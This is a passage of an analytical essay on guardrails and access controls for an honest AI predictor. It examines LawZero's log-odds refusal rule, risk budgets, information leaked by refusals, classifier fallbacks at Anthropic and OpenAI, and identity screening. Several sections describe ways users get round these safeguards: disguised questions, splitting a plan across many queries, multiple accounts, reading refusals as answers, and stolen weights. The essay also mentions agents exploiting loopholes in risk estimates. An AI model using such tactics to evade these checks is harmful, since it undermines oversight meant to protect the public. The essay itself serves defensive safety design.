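The most persuasive combination of methods had an estimated effect of 15.9 points. In those conversations, the AI made about 22 checkable claims, and nearly 30% of them were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. But the false claims don't seem to have made the AI more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims and was no more persuasive. Persuasiveness depended mainly on the number of claims. An honest predictor could therefore be very useful to a propagandist, who could ask it which of a thousand arguments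 for the sale are true, use those, and leave out the true arguments against the sale.

### Whether honesty protects the person predicted

In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues define an honest predictor as calibrated, fair and non-strategic. These properties protect the person who asks from being misled. When the campaign manager asks whether the engineer leaked the report, that protection covers him but not the engineer, who may never find out that he asked.

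Calibrated probabilities give the people being assessed some protection against false certainty. Suppose a government is looking for the organisers of a banned protest movement, and the predictor gives each of 500 people a 20% probability of being one. If it is calibrated, about 100 of them are organisers and 400 are not. An overconfident system might have identified all 500 as organisers. A court that required proof would convict none of them on a probability of 20%, but a government willing to detain 400 bystanders to catch 100 organisers could use the predictions to detain all 500. Better data would spare the bystanders but expose more of the organisers, who in this case most need protection.

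An honest prediction about someone can benefit that person as well as whoever asked for it. A patient usually benefits when a doctor learns that she is likely to miss an appointment, and a bank customer is better off if the bank can tell that a caller is deceiving him. A ban on all predictions about people would remove these benefits.

When their interests do conflict, the engineer's protection depends on whether the people who set up the guardrail counted harm to her as harm. Even a guardrail that did count it could not identify who was asking from the question alone. A bank and a scammer, for example, both want to know which customers are easiest to deceive.

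## Refusing to answer when predicted harm is too high

The campaign manager and the poisoner get answers only if the guardrail allows it. Bengio and colleagues published the current version of the guardrail's rule in July 2026. Their safety argument does not cover deliberate misuse, but the rule is also LawZero's main technical defence against malicious users.

### How the rule works

Suppose the poisoner asks whether a certain concentration of the chemical would make people ill, and the honest answer is 0.9. The system then goes through these steps:

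1. The designers have already described a harmful event H in ordinary language, such as "someone deliberately poisons a town's water this year".
2. The Predictor works out its answer, and the scaffold holds it back.
3. The Predictor estimates the probability of H if the scaffold releases the answer.
4. It estimates the probability of H if the scaffold returns "no prediction" instead.
5. The scaffold converts both estimates to log-odds and subtracts one from the other.
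6. If the difference reaches a threshold, α, the scaffold withholds the answer. Otherwise it releases it.

As a formula, the difference is

rise = logit P(H | context, release) − logit P(H | context, withhold)

where logit p is the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). A negative difference counts as zero.

Both estimates concern the effect of an action, as in the planning loop. A question about poisoning a reservoir may suggest that the asker is dangerous, but this raises both estimates, and only the change the answer itself would cause counts towards the threshold.

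The rule does not consider benefits unrelated to H. If two answers raise the odds of H equally, the rule treats them the same, even if one would help cure a disease and the other would only settle a trivia question.

### Ratios and added risk

A rise in log-odds is the logarithm of the factor by which the odds grow. If an answer raises the chance of H from 1 to 3 in a million, the odds triple and the log-odds rise by ln 3, or about 1.10. If it raises the chance from 1% to 1.2%, the odds grow by only about a fifth and the log-odds rise by about 0.18.

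| Chance of H if withheld | Chance of H if released | Rise in log-odds | Added chance, per million | Decision at a threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 3 in a million | 1.10 | 2 | Withhold |
| 1% | 1.2% | 0.18 | 2,000 | Release |
| 1% | 1.7% | 0.54 | 7,000 | Withhold |
| 50% | 60% | 0.41 | 100,000 | Release |

With a threshold of 0.5, the guardrail blocks an answer that raises the probability of harm by two in a million but releases one that raises it by 2,000 in a million.

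This scale suits the problem that Bengio and colleagues mainly had in mind, which is catching a Predictor that steers towards an outcome that would almost never happen by chance. A tripling of a tiny probability is a warning sign of such steering. The scale suits misuse less well, because the expected number of people hurt depends on both the added probability and how bad the event is. Anterola and colleagues argue that thresholds for misuse should rest on expected harm, which takes both into account. If each event in the first two rows would kill 1,000 people, releasing the answer adds 0.002 expected deaths in the first row and 2 in the second. If the event in the first row would instead kill a million people, the two answers are equally bad. The rule does not adjust for severity, but designers could set a lower threshold for worse events.

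To keep the logarithms finite, the 2026 paper replaces any probability below a fixed minimum with that minimum, which can erase differences between very rare events. If designers set the minimum at 1 in 100,000, the estimates of 1 and 3 in a million both become 1 in 100,000, so the difference between them disappears and the guardrail releases the answer.

### A hundred small answers

The threshold α applies to a single answer. Bengio and colleagues set a separate limit, A_safe, on how far all the answers in a deployment may together raise the log-odds of H, compared with a system that refuses every question.

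An operator can keep every answer below the threshold α and still exceed A_safe. Suppose α is 0.5 and each of a hundred answers adds 0.04 to the log-odds of harm. If the increases add up, the total is 4, which multiplies the odds by about 55. A chance of 1 in a million becomes about 55 in a million, and a chance of 1% becomes about 36%.

The increases from single answers may not simply add up. Ten answers identifying the same chemical as toxic help little more than one, but two answers that are useless separately may complete a plan together. The 2026 paper therefore calls on designers to establish how the effects of single answers combine.

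If they can do this for a limited number of answers, they can divide A_safe into a risk budget. One way is to give each answer a fixed allowance. With an A_safe of 1 and a hundred answers, each may add at most 0.01, so the guardrail would block any answer that adds 0.04. Another way is to keep a running balance and have the scaffold subtract the estimated rise each time it releases an answer. Answers that add 0.04 would use up the balance after 25 releases. Bengio and colleagues leave the details to future work, including whether the balance should ever reset.

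If a public service spreads a budget of 1 over a million answers, each answer can add only 0.000001, which is probably much smaller than the error in any estimate. If all users share one budget, honest chemists could use it up quickly, or a vandal could exhaust it on purpose. If each user has a separate budget, the poisoner can open several accounts, and if the budgets reset every month, he can wait for the next reset.

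Privacy researchers have studied similar budgets for longer, to limit how much a system's answers can reveal about a confidential record. *From One Query to Many* (2026) warns that a budget for one response is not a budget for the whole deployment. The simplest bound on the total is the budget per response multiplied by the number of responses. More refined mathematics often lowers this bound only slightly, for example from 100 to 98.8 for 100 responses with a budget of 1 each. *Answer-Only Disclosure* (2026) describes a ledger that subtracts from a budget as a model writes its answer, and recommends keeping a ledger for each document because budgets add up across answers. A custodian could similarly keep one for each dangerous subject.

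*Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024) applies the idea to harmful knowledge. It considers an attacker who pieces together the answer to a forbidden question from the answers to permitted ones, and bounds the expected leakage over a set number of interactions. Its method for combining the leaks assumes the questions are fixed in advance, but a real attacker can choose each question after reading the last answer.

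### The 2024 paper behind the rule

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) proposed an earlier guardrail to stop an AI agent from taking dangerous actions. The true probability that an action will cause harm depends on which theory of the world is true, which nobody knows, so they looked for an estimate that was unlikely to be too low.

They assumed that the true theory is on the system's list of theories and has a prior probability above zero. They also assumed that someone has already specified harm as an event that either happens or doesn't.

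When every observation is an independent draw from the same source, their method multiplies each theory's posterior weight by the chance of harm it predicts, and picks the theory with the largest product. They prove that, after enough observations, the chance of harm under this theory is at least as high as the true chance, but the proof does not establish how many observations are enough.

An agent's observations are not independent, because what it sees depends on what it has done. In this case, the method ranks the theories from most to least likely and shortlists each one whose weight is at least a fraction s of the combined weight of that theory and all likelier ones. The guardrail then uses the highest probability of harm under any shortlisted theory.

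Suppose an agent at the treatment plant proposes to switch disinfectants, and there are four theories about what would happen:

| Theory | Weight | Share of the combined weight | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 100% | 1% |
| B | 0.30 | 33% | 2% |
| C | 0.08 | 8% | 40% |
| D | 0.02 | 2% | 90% |

The weighted average chance of harm is about 6%. If s is 5%, the shortlist contains A, B and C, and the guardrail uses a 40% chance of harm. If s is 1%, the shortlist also contains D, and the figure rises to 90%. If s is 20%, only A and B remain, and the figure drops to 2%.

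To guarantee a 95% probability that the estimate is high enough at every moment, s must be less than 5% of the true theory's prior. If that prior is one in a million, s must be below one in 20 million. With s that small, many far-fetched theories will stay on the shortlist, and one of them may well predict disaster.

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each arm had a random set of features, and a hidden rule determined which features paid. The agent learned from its winnings and favoured arms it expected to pay well, but if a payout was too high, the machine exploded and the game ended. This imitated situations where profit conflicts with safety. A game lasted at most 25 pulls, and the team averaged the results over 10,000 games.

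The guardrail rejected almost every arm when s was close to zero, so there were few explosions but also low winnings. When s was close to one, it rarely rejected anything, and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values of s, it did about as well as a guardrail that averaged over the theories. The averaging guardrail prevented every explosion when its threshold was low, but not when the threshold was high.

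Even a guardrail that knew the true theory allowed many explosions when it accepted any arm with up to a 10% chance of exploding, because small risks can accumulate. A player who takes a 10% risk 25 times has a 93% chance of at least one explosion (1 − 0.9^25).

Overcaution came first in the paper's list of open problems. Another was how to stop an agent from finding loopholes in the risk estimate.

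### What followed

In 2025, Bengio and colleagues proposed a guardrail for the Scientist AI. The guardrail would consider several interpretations of a written safety rule, estimate the probability that an answer violates at least one plausible interpretation, and reject the answer if that probability is too high. The rejected task could then go to a simpler AI with narrower abilities. They also required the guardrail to be at least as capable as the system it guards.

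The July 2026 rule is based on how much releasing an answer would change the chance of harm, whereas the 2024 rule used the total chance of harm. The newer rule also uses an average over theories with a cautious threshold, instead of the most alarming plausible theory. These changes should lead to fewer refusals, but the protection is weaker because the 2026 argument holds only relative to the posterior, which can be wrong, while the 2024 bound concerns the true probability of harm.

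*SAGE* (2026) describes a guardrail for generative AI that uses a worst-case estimate, the highest risk across a set of plausible posteriors. Its five possible responses are a normal answer, a limited safe answer, a refusal that redirects the user, an internal review, and a pre-authorised incident process. A predictor could similarly give a rounded probability when an exact one would be too useful for causing harm.

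*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) gives a theoretical result about overcaution. It describes an agent that suspends its usual policy when even the best available plan looks bad enough, and proves that this happens rarely. But no algorithm can always determine whether that condition holds, and the result covers an agent's own actions, not people who ask questions with bad intentions.

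LawZero's immediate goal is a guardrail that companies could attach to existing AI models, according to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*. The July 2026 paper proposes experiments to test its assumptions but reports no trials of the rule.

### Who decides what counts as harm

People choose how to define H, and their choice can reverse the guardrail's decision. In the earlier example of the engineer whose reservoir contains the chemical, if H is "someone deliberately poisons a town's water", releasing the answer of 0.9 might triple a tiny risk. The guardrail therefore withholds the answer, the engineer leaves the taps on, and people fall ill. If H is instead "people fall ill from this town's water", releasing the answer lowers the chance of H because she will shut the intake, so the guardrail releases it.

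The 2026 paper assumes that withholding an answer is the cautious choice and says that cases where withholding one is risky need separate analysis. Such cases are common in medicine, engineering and public health.

Bengio and colleagues call the choice of H a very difficult normative question. They say a definition that could withstand determined optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They think an imperfect H is good enough for their purposes, because training doesn't push the Predictor to exploit its gaps. A malicious user, however, has good reason to look for those gaps. For example, if H covers only attacks on a whole town, the user can ask about poisoning a single household.

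Existing safety rules don't provide a ready-made H. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) finds that current thresholds are largely qualitative, which makes them hard to enforce consistently. The log-odds rule needs a clearly defined event and a numerical threshold, and the people who set them may profit from answering more questions.

Even a precise policy may be impossible to enforce perfectly. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) considers a language model that can produce any finite text. It proves that a guard can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one only if an algorithm can decide which outputs break the policy. If no such algorithm exists, a guard that blocks everything forbidden must also block infinitely many permitted outputs. The proof doesn't show how often a guard would make mistakes in practice. It also doesn't strictly apply to the Predictor,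 which takes questions of limited length and returns a single number. The Predictor's guardrail faces a more ordinary difficulty because it must forecast what a stranger will do.

### What the guardrail knows about intent

The guardrail can make inferences only from the question and whatever else the scaffold includes in the context, such as earlier questions. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) warns that sophisticated attackers know how to make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. Verifying who is asking requires a separate system.

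Even good information about intent may not change the decision. Suppose a poisoner has a 10% chance of success without the answer and a 30% chance with it. Let H be "the person asking poisons a reservoir". If one in 10,000 people who ask the question is a poisoner, the answer raises the probability of H from 1 to 3 in 100,000. If one in 100 is a poisoner, it raises the probability from 1 to 3 in 1,000. The log-odds rise by about 1.10 in both cases. The share of poisoners has almost no effect on this rise, so the guardrail would treat a group of engineers like a much more suspicious group.

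Now let H be "anyone poisons a reservoir this year", and suppose that other people's plots already give it a probability of 1 in 10,000. The share of poisoners then matters:

| Poisoners among those asking | Chance of H if withheld, per 10,000 | Chance of H if released, per 10,000 | Rise in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 0.17 |
| 1 in 100 | 11 | 31 | 1.04 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the guardrail now answers the engineers and refuses the suspicious group. But its decision also depends on how many unrelated plots exist. In a more violent year, giving the same person the same answer would raise predicted harm by less, so the guardrail would be more lenient.

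The Predictor's mistakes about chemistry may do less damage than its mistakes about people. If it wrongly predicts that the chemical is harmless, the guardrail will release the answer, but the answer will mislead the poisoner. He gets an accurate answer if the Predictor is right about the chemical but wrong about him.

### Answers that are available elsewhere

If a toxicology handbook already contains the number, releasing it barely changes the chance of H, so the guardrail should release it. The rule therefore compares the chance of H with and without the release, which is also how uplift is measured.

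Some companies reason in a similar way about gaps in their safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) proposes a scale that rates a gap's severity partly by how much it lets a user do beyond what existing tools, including weaker AI models, already allow.

The comparison can fail when several organisations make it. Suppose two companies run equally good predictors, and each would answer the poisoner. Each guardrail correctly estimates that a refusal would only send him to the other company, so both release the answer. If both refused, he would not get the answer, but neither guardrail can make the other refuse.

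The Predictor also has to estimate whether the person asking would find the information on their own. A toxicologist could find a fact published in an obscure journal, but a novice might not.

### What a refusal gives away

Suppose the poisoner asks about 20 chemicals, three of which would work. The Predictor returns low probabilities for the other 17, and the guardrail releases those answers because they don't help him. It refuses to answer about the three, so he can identify them from the refusals if he knows how the guardrail works.

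Before he asked, each chemical had a 15% chance of being one of the three dangerous ones. If the guardrail is perfectly accurate, a refusal makes him almost certain that a chemical is one of them. If it also refused half of the harmless chemicals, the chance after a refusal would be only 26% (3 out of 11.5). False alarms frustrate honest users, but they would also make it harder for him to identify the dangerous chemicals.

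Leaks of this kind can even undermine the rule. If the poisoner treats a refusal as a yes, H is almost as likely after a refusal as after the answer. The difference between the two likelihoods is then small, so the rule as written could release the answer. The limit on the whole deployment should still reflect the problem, because it compares the system with one that refuses every question, so that its refusals reveal nothing.

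The scaffold could instead use only the question to decide whether to refuse, before the Predictor computes the answer. It would then refuse all 20 questions, so the refusals would no longer reveal which chemicals were harmful. But a toxicologist who needed to know that the 17 were harmless would also get no answer.

Displaying the harm score would reveal more than a bare refusal. The poisoner could submit versions of his plan and keep whichever changes raised the score, as the glue maker did with recipes. The score would help him improve the plan even if the guardrail blocked every answer. An explanation of the refusal could help him just as much if it named the step that made his plan dangerous.

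### What false alarms cost research

Most people who ask about dangerous subjects have good reasons, so even an accurate guardrail mostly refuses honest people. Suppose a service receives a million biology questions, 100 of them from attackers, and its guardrail blocks 95% of the attackers' questions and 2% of the rest. It refuses 95 questions from attackers and about 20,000 from honest users, so more than 99% of its refusals are false alarms.

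Raising the harm threshold for refusal would let the predictor answer more legitimate questions, but also more questions from attackers. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on what the legitimate users need the answers for. A student who is refused an explanation of how viruses replicate can usually find another one, but a team developing a vaccine may have no substitute for a prediction about the live virus it has to grow.

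Anthropic cites captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed after isolating components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A guardrail based only on the risk of poisoning might have blocked the questions that led to the drug. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* points out that even a guardrail that stops every unsafe output could create risk through what it excludes.

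### Safeguards in use in 2026

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it blocked almost all biology requests, accepting that many of them would be harmless. It did this so that people could use the model for other subjects while its researchers improved the safeguards.

Anthropic relies largely on classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check users' requests and the model's outputs. When a biology classifier detects a risky task, the service sends the request to Claude Opus 5, which is less capable in biology. Anthropic uses a similar fallback for many blocked requests to Fable 5.1.

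In August, Anthropic rewrote its rules for which biology requests are risky, retrained the classifier, and reported about 85% fewer biology fallbacks in its tests. This suggests that most of the earlier fallbacks were unnecessary by the revised standard. Users can now get more help with symptoms, laboratory results and biology lessons. But Fable 5 still hands requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, so Anthropic says it is not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. The engineer's question is about toxicology, so the weaker model would probably answer it.

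The classifiers sort requests by subject and apparent purpose, and block some probably harmless requests as a safety margin. Unlike LawZero's rule, they do not estimate how much an answer would change the chance of a named event, which makes them cruder but also less revealing. If nearly every toxicology question triggers a fallback, the poisoner does not learn from it which chemical would work.

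A fallback also inconveniences honest users less than a refusal, since they still get an answer. It resembles the simpler AI that Bengio and colleagues suggested in 2025. However, Anthropic's classifiers do not meet the group's other requirement, that the guard be at least as capable as the system it guards. A small classifier takes less compute to run on every request, but it may miss a danger that the larger model would recognise. Determined users sometimes get around safeguards of this kind.

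According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, classifiers for Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 check everything the model reads, including files, search results and its memory of earlier conversations. Anthropic also considers signals of how trustworthy an account is. LawZero's scaffold could use the same information as context when estimating harm.

Anthropic also released the model underlying Fable 5 as Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and at first went only to a small group of trusted partners working on cyber defence. Anthropic could do this because it controls both the model and the classifiers. An operator of LawZero's Predictor would have the same control, and could leave out the guardrail instead of having to find a gap in H or disguise a question.

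## Deciding who may ask and what they may ask

The guardrail can estimate what an answer might do, but it has little information about the person asking. The custodian, which holds the weights and decides who may use the predictor, can find out more before anyone asks a question. It can check a would-be poisoner's identity, ask who employs him, restrict his questions and close his account.

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) named this approach. Under structured access, people use a model without having full access to it, usually through a service that runs on the developer's computers. Use controls govern who may use the model, for what purpose and how. Modification and reproduction controls stop people from altering the model or building a copy that lacks the use controls.

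Structured access differs from secrecy, which gives outsiders no benefit from the model, and from open release, which gives them full access, including the ability to remove the safeguards. Shevlane argues that publishing only part of a model does not solve the problem, because anyone who knows enough to use it for good also knows enough to misuse it. Microsoft researchers tried this with DialoGPT, a chatbot that sometimes produced offensive text. They published the model without the last piece of code needed to generate text, so it was useless to anyone who didn't find a substitute online and fully usable by anyone who did.

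An interface lets people use a tool without having its design, and the developer can withdraw access later. Withdrawing access to a scientific predictor achieves less, because its product is information. The custodian can close a toxicologist's account, but it cannot take back a probability she has already received or stop her from posting it.

### What each control catches and misses

| Control | Whom or what it catches | Whom or what it misses |
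|---|---|---|
| Proof of identity | People who open many accounts or return after a ban | Anyone whose record is clean |
| Institutional vouching | Loners with no affiliation | Trusted insiders, and institutions that are part of the plot |
| Approved purpose | People with no plausible reason to ask | People with a real job and a hidden second purpose |
| Limits on question types and detail | Direct requests for dangerous answers | Disguised questions, and answers pieced together from vague replies |
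| Logging | Culprits, after the event | People who do not fear being traced |
| Review across many queries | Plans split into harmless-looking questions | Plans that need few questions, or that several people share out |
| Withdrawal of access | Further questions | Answers already given |

Identity checks support most of the other controls. If each application had an independent 1% chance of being approved, a poisoner who could apply under 70 names would have about an even chance of getting in. Thieves can also take over an approved account. To prevent this, OpenAI requires individual members of its cybersecurity scheme to use a physical security key, according to OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber common issues and troubleshooting*. Members must also pass a government ID check, and those who do not secure their accounts go back to standard access, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI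 requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*.

Having institutions vouch for users works only if the institutions are honest. Anthropic cites a 2026 US intelligence assessment that several states probably have active offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. Such a state could give its scientists real passports and references from a real institute.

A user's purpose is easier to check in cybersecurity than in biology. OpenAI's cyber scheme covers only systems that the user owns or has explicit permission to test, and the system's owner can confirm this. A virus has no owner who could do the same, so a reviewer in biology has to rely on credentials and project plans.

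Vague answers give less protection than they seem to. Suppose the interface reports only whether a glue is more or less than 50% likely to hold at a given temperature. A glue maker can find the temperature where the answer changes by halving the range with each question. Ten questions narrow it to less than a thousandth of the original range. The custodian has to look at the questions together to catch this.

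### Managed access for biological tools

The most detailed proposal for biology comes from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit security organisation. Carter and Butchello (2026), in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, drew on interviews with developers, funders and other experts. They divide tools into four risk levels:

| Risk level | Who may have the full model | Who may use it through an interface |
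|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Legitimate users with a reason to use the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4, high | Legitimate users with a specific project that requires it | Legitimate users with a reason to use the tool |

Above the first level, the rules for an interface are one step more lenient because the host can monitor use and keep the safeguards in place. To count as legitimate, a user needs a working email address or phone number and a link to a suitable institution. To establish the user's reason, the host might check official identification and look for publications or a relevant company mission. To confirm a specific project, it might examine funding documents and contact a colleague who knows the work.

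A tool that predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules is an example of level 1. Level 4 would include a model trained on the genomes of dangerous pathogens and validated with new experiments on their variants. Carter and Butchello would also consider a higher level for tools that produce novel designs or work across many organisms.

Companies that make DNA to order often ask for signed approval from the customer's biosafety officer when an order is risky. Carter and Butchello recommend lighter checks for software, partly because it supplies no physical material. That is a good reason when an attacker lacks materials, but a weaker one when a group already has a laboratory and needs better theory.

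In *Know Your Scientist*, Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) focus more on who the customer is than on what they request. They propose three tiers of checks inspired by the rules banks follow against money laundering. They argue that filtering requests works poorly in biology because nobody can reliably predict what a new biological sequence will do. A good scientific predictor might remove that obstacle, but it still would not reveal the customer's intentions.

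A custodian can also control the training data. Carter and Butchello point out that anyone with a model's code, training data and enough computing power can build an equivalent. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) reports that more than 100 scientists have called for tighter controls on sensitive biological data. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) treats controls on data and on tools as complementary. A custodian could combine the two by training a predictor without the most sensitive data and letting approved laboratories supply their own sensitive data as context when they ask a question.

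These schemes are at an early stage. NTI plans to define its risk tiers more clearly and work with partners on a platform to demonstrate managed access, according to its biosecurity expert Jaime Yassif. The vaccine coalition CEPI plans tiers for its collection of data and AI tools, whose users will include researchers, health officials and vaccine manufacturers around the world.

### Trusted access at OpenAI and Anthropic

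OpenAI offers approved organisations wider use of its mainline models for biology. The terms in OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* require an applicant to prove its identity and affiliation and describe a purpose that fits its institution's mission. The customer may then use the models only for approved work, such as vaccine development or public health. It must report suspected misuse within 24 hours and cover third parties' claims if someone uses its access in breach of the terms. OpenAI can suspend access at its sole discretion, without a refund.

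GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's most capable model for life sciences research, has a separate access scheme. The company's *Request access* describes a limited release to eligible institutions, so an independent biologist cannot get access by verifying her identity.

Anthropic's general models block most cybersecurity work. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) offers vetted professionals reduced blocking in three tiers, whose rules Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) sets out:

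- **Defense** covers work such as analysing malware. Security teams, infrastructure operators and maintainers of open-source software can apply, as can researchers with a record of reporting flaws.
- **Red Team** adds authorised attempts to break into systems, and only organisations can apply.
- **Specialized** has the fewest restrictions. It is for a small group authorised to test systems such as power grids and flight systems, and Anthropic vets each member together with the US government.

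In biology, Anthropic has moved more slowly. Its *Expanding support for scientists*, from August 2026, announces 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions for scientists worldwide. The head of a laboratory passes a verification check and then adds the other members, so Anthropic relies on one person to vouch for the rest. But biologists and chemists on this plan get only the weaker Opus models. Anthropic is working with the US government on a separate scheme for stronger models, which had enrolled its first participants by then. Anthropic did not say how many people it had admitted or refused, so outsiders cannot judge how strict the scheme is.

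Access rules also fail if the custodian cannot check whether users meet them. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably verify nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone (ERP Today, *Anthropic’s Ban Lift and Claude Science Launch Test the New Rules*). Two weeks later, the government let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos 5 again. Meanwhile, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the administration had approved, but objected to such a process becoming the long-term default (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*).

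### One malicious user among 100,000

Suppose 100,000 people apply to use a predictor and one of them is malicious. A screen that is right 99% of the time for both groups will probably flag the malicious applicant, but it will also flag about 1,000 honest ones. A flagged applicant therefore has only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being malicious.

The screen is still useful, because it cuts the malicious applicant's chance of getting in from 100% to 1%. But a flag is a reason to look more closely, and a custodian that treated it as proof of bad intent would almost always be wrong. It could add a second check that is also right 99% of the time and makes its errors independently:

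| Procedure | Honest people refused | Malicious applicant's chance of getting in |
|---|---|---|
| One check | 1,000 | 1% |
| A second check for those who fail the first | 10 | 2% |
| Everyone must pass both checks | 1,990 | 0.01% |

The rule in the second row works like an appeal. It spares 990 honest people from refusal but doubles the malicious applicant's small chance of approval. If each appeal takes two hours, 1,000 of them take about a year of one employee's time. Requiring everyone to pass both checks makes more sense for answers that could contribute to a catastrophe.

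In practice, errors in separate checks are rarely independent. A forged reference might fool two reviewers, and an honest scientist at an unfamiliar institute might fail two checks for the same reason. An appeal helps most if it uses new evidence, such as a call to one of the applicant's colleagues, instead of having someone else read the same form.

Screening fewer people also reduces false alarms. If only 2,000 of the applicants want answers on dangerous subjects, the custodian can screen those 2,000 and admit the other 98,000 without a check. It will then flag about 20 honest people instead of 1,000. The malicious applicant must go through screening to get the answers he wants, unless he can disguise his questions.

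Repeated reviews add false alarms. If a monthly review of the logs wrongly flags 1% of honest users, and the errors are independent, about 11% of honest users will be flagged at least once within a year. But reviewers can also combine weak evidence from several questions. Suppose an approved battery chemist asks how a toxin behaves in water, and a poisoner is 50 times as likely to ask this as an honest battery chemist. The chance that she is a poisoner rises from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 2,000. If further questions are equally strong, independent evidence, a second raises the chance to about 2.4% and a third to about 56%.

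But an honest chemist who has just started studying leaks from old batteries might ask all three questions. Because these clues are related, they are weaker evidence than the calculation suggests, so the custodian should ask her about the new project before closing her account.

The 99% figure is hard to establish. Successful appeals give some idea of how often a screen rejects honest people, but a custodian will know of very few malicious applicants, so it cannot easily measure how many the screen misses. The custodian could hire testers to submit false applications, although they may be less well prepared than a state.

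### Who is excluded and who gets in anyway

An average error rate can hide unequal treatment. Suppose 10,000 of the 100,000 applicants work at institutions the reviewers do not know, and the screen wrongly rejects 7% of them but only a third of 1% of everyone else. The total is still 1,000 wrongful rejections, but 700 of them fall on a tenth of the applicants. Carter and Butchello warn that tests of legitimacy often favour established, well-funded institutions over newer and poorer ones, particularly in the Global South.

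They reply that an interface can also widen access, because an open model is of little use to someone who cannot run it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) estimated that running the largest version of Meta's open model Llama 3.1 required at least $200,000 worth of processors. Experts whom Carter and Butchello consulted also called for flexible criteria, human reviewers instead of purely automated checks, and free or cheap access for legitimate users. These measures would help a scientist at a little-known university, but not a scientist excluded because of her nationality.

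Structured access also makes independent scrutiny harder. An auditor needs roughly 400 statements that the predictor rated 90% likely to estimate, within three percentage points, how many such statements are true. She needs more for each dangerous subject she checks, and she may not have permission to ask about those subjects. Solaiman and colleagues note that a provider can change a hosted model without notice, so she may be unable to repeat her test. Shevlane suggests that outside researchers could send in an analysis program for the developer to run on the model, and that governments could require a minimum level of access. Without such a requirement, the custodian can refuse access to critics as well as to people seeking poisons.

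The privacy objection is that logs of a laboratory's questions can reveal an unpublished idea or a future patent. LeMagIT, a French trade publication, describes Anthropic's cyber scheme as an exchange in which specialists accept closer monitoring to get models without the usual filters (*Cybersécurité et IA : Anthropic étend son Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). One of Carter and Butchello's interviewees said some scientists may not want to identify themselves for fear that their research interests could lead to funding cuts or intimidation. Shevlane replies that custodians can monitor use in ways that preserve privacy. For example, software could review the logs and show a person only the ones it flags. That would reduce casual snooping, but reviewers would still read the work of the many honest people the software flags by mistake.

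Insiders are the hardest case. A water company employee who plans to poison the supply has a real name and employer, and a good reason to ask about contamination. OpenAI's biology terms address this by making the customer watch its own staff. They refer to channels for reporting misconduct, regular reviews of who has access, background checks where appropriate, and a named person who monitors use of the scheme. A colleague who knows the project may notice a strange question that a distant reviewer would miss. But this depends on the customer's competence, and it does nothing if the customer itself is running a weapons project.

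### When one predictor covers every science

NTI's framework assigns a risk level to each tool, which works when the tool does one job, but no single level suits a predictor that covers every science. Level 4 would require a glue maker to prove his identity and his reason for using the predictor, even under the more lenient rules for an interface, while level 1 would let a poisoner use it without any checks.

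The custodian would therefore have to set the level for each question, much as Anthropic does when Fable 5 passes toxicology questions to a weaker model. But many questions span several fields. The engineer's question about her reservoir involves toxicology, water treatment and public health, and she may have approval for only one of them. If approval in any one field is enough, the poisoner can apply in the field with the loosest checks, but if all three are required, the engineer may get her answer too late.

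A custodian could instead train a separate predictor for each field. That would make access easier to control but would lose much of the benefit of a general system, such as using a theory from materials science to explain a problem in medicine. It might also fail to keep the fields apart, because a predictor that reasons from causes could work out some toxicology from chemistry and physiology without being trained on it.

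A custodian could also tie approval to a project. The engineer would register her investigation of the leak and receive answers in every field it touches until the investigation ends. Reviewers could compare her questions with the project she registered, and a thief who took over her account would get only the answers that project allows. This arrangement suits basic research less well, since scientists often cannot say in advance which fields they will need. A biologist with an unexpected result would have to apply again before she could follow it into chemistry. If the custodian avoided that delay by giving her permanent approval in every field, her account would be the kind most useful to an insider or a thief.

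## Protecting, releasing or withholding the weights

Every rule about who may use the predictor depends on the custodian having the only copies of the weights. Someone with another copy can use the predictor without an account, and nobody can log their questions or limit how many they ask.

A stolen copy of a chatbot usually keeps some of its safeguards, because its makers train it to refuse dangerous requests and the effects of that training are stored in the weights, as *AI Security Priorities* (2026) points out. The thief has to remove them with further training. LawZero's Predictor isn't trained to refuse. It gives honest probabilities on every subject, and its guardrail is separate code in the scaffold, so a stolen copy would answer a poisoner's questions without further training. He would have to write his own scaffold, but that can be a short program, even if it plans for him.

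Running a model is also far cheaper than training one. RAND (2024) cites a reported $78 million to train GPT-4 and estimates that running such a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (words or parts of words). If each question to a predictor took a thousand tokens, a million questions would cost less than $5,000. A predictor that averages over many theories might use far more tokens per answer, but the thief would still save the full cost of training.

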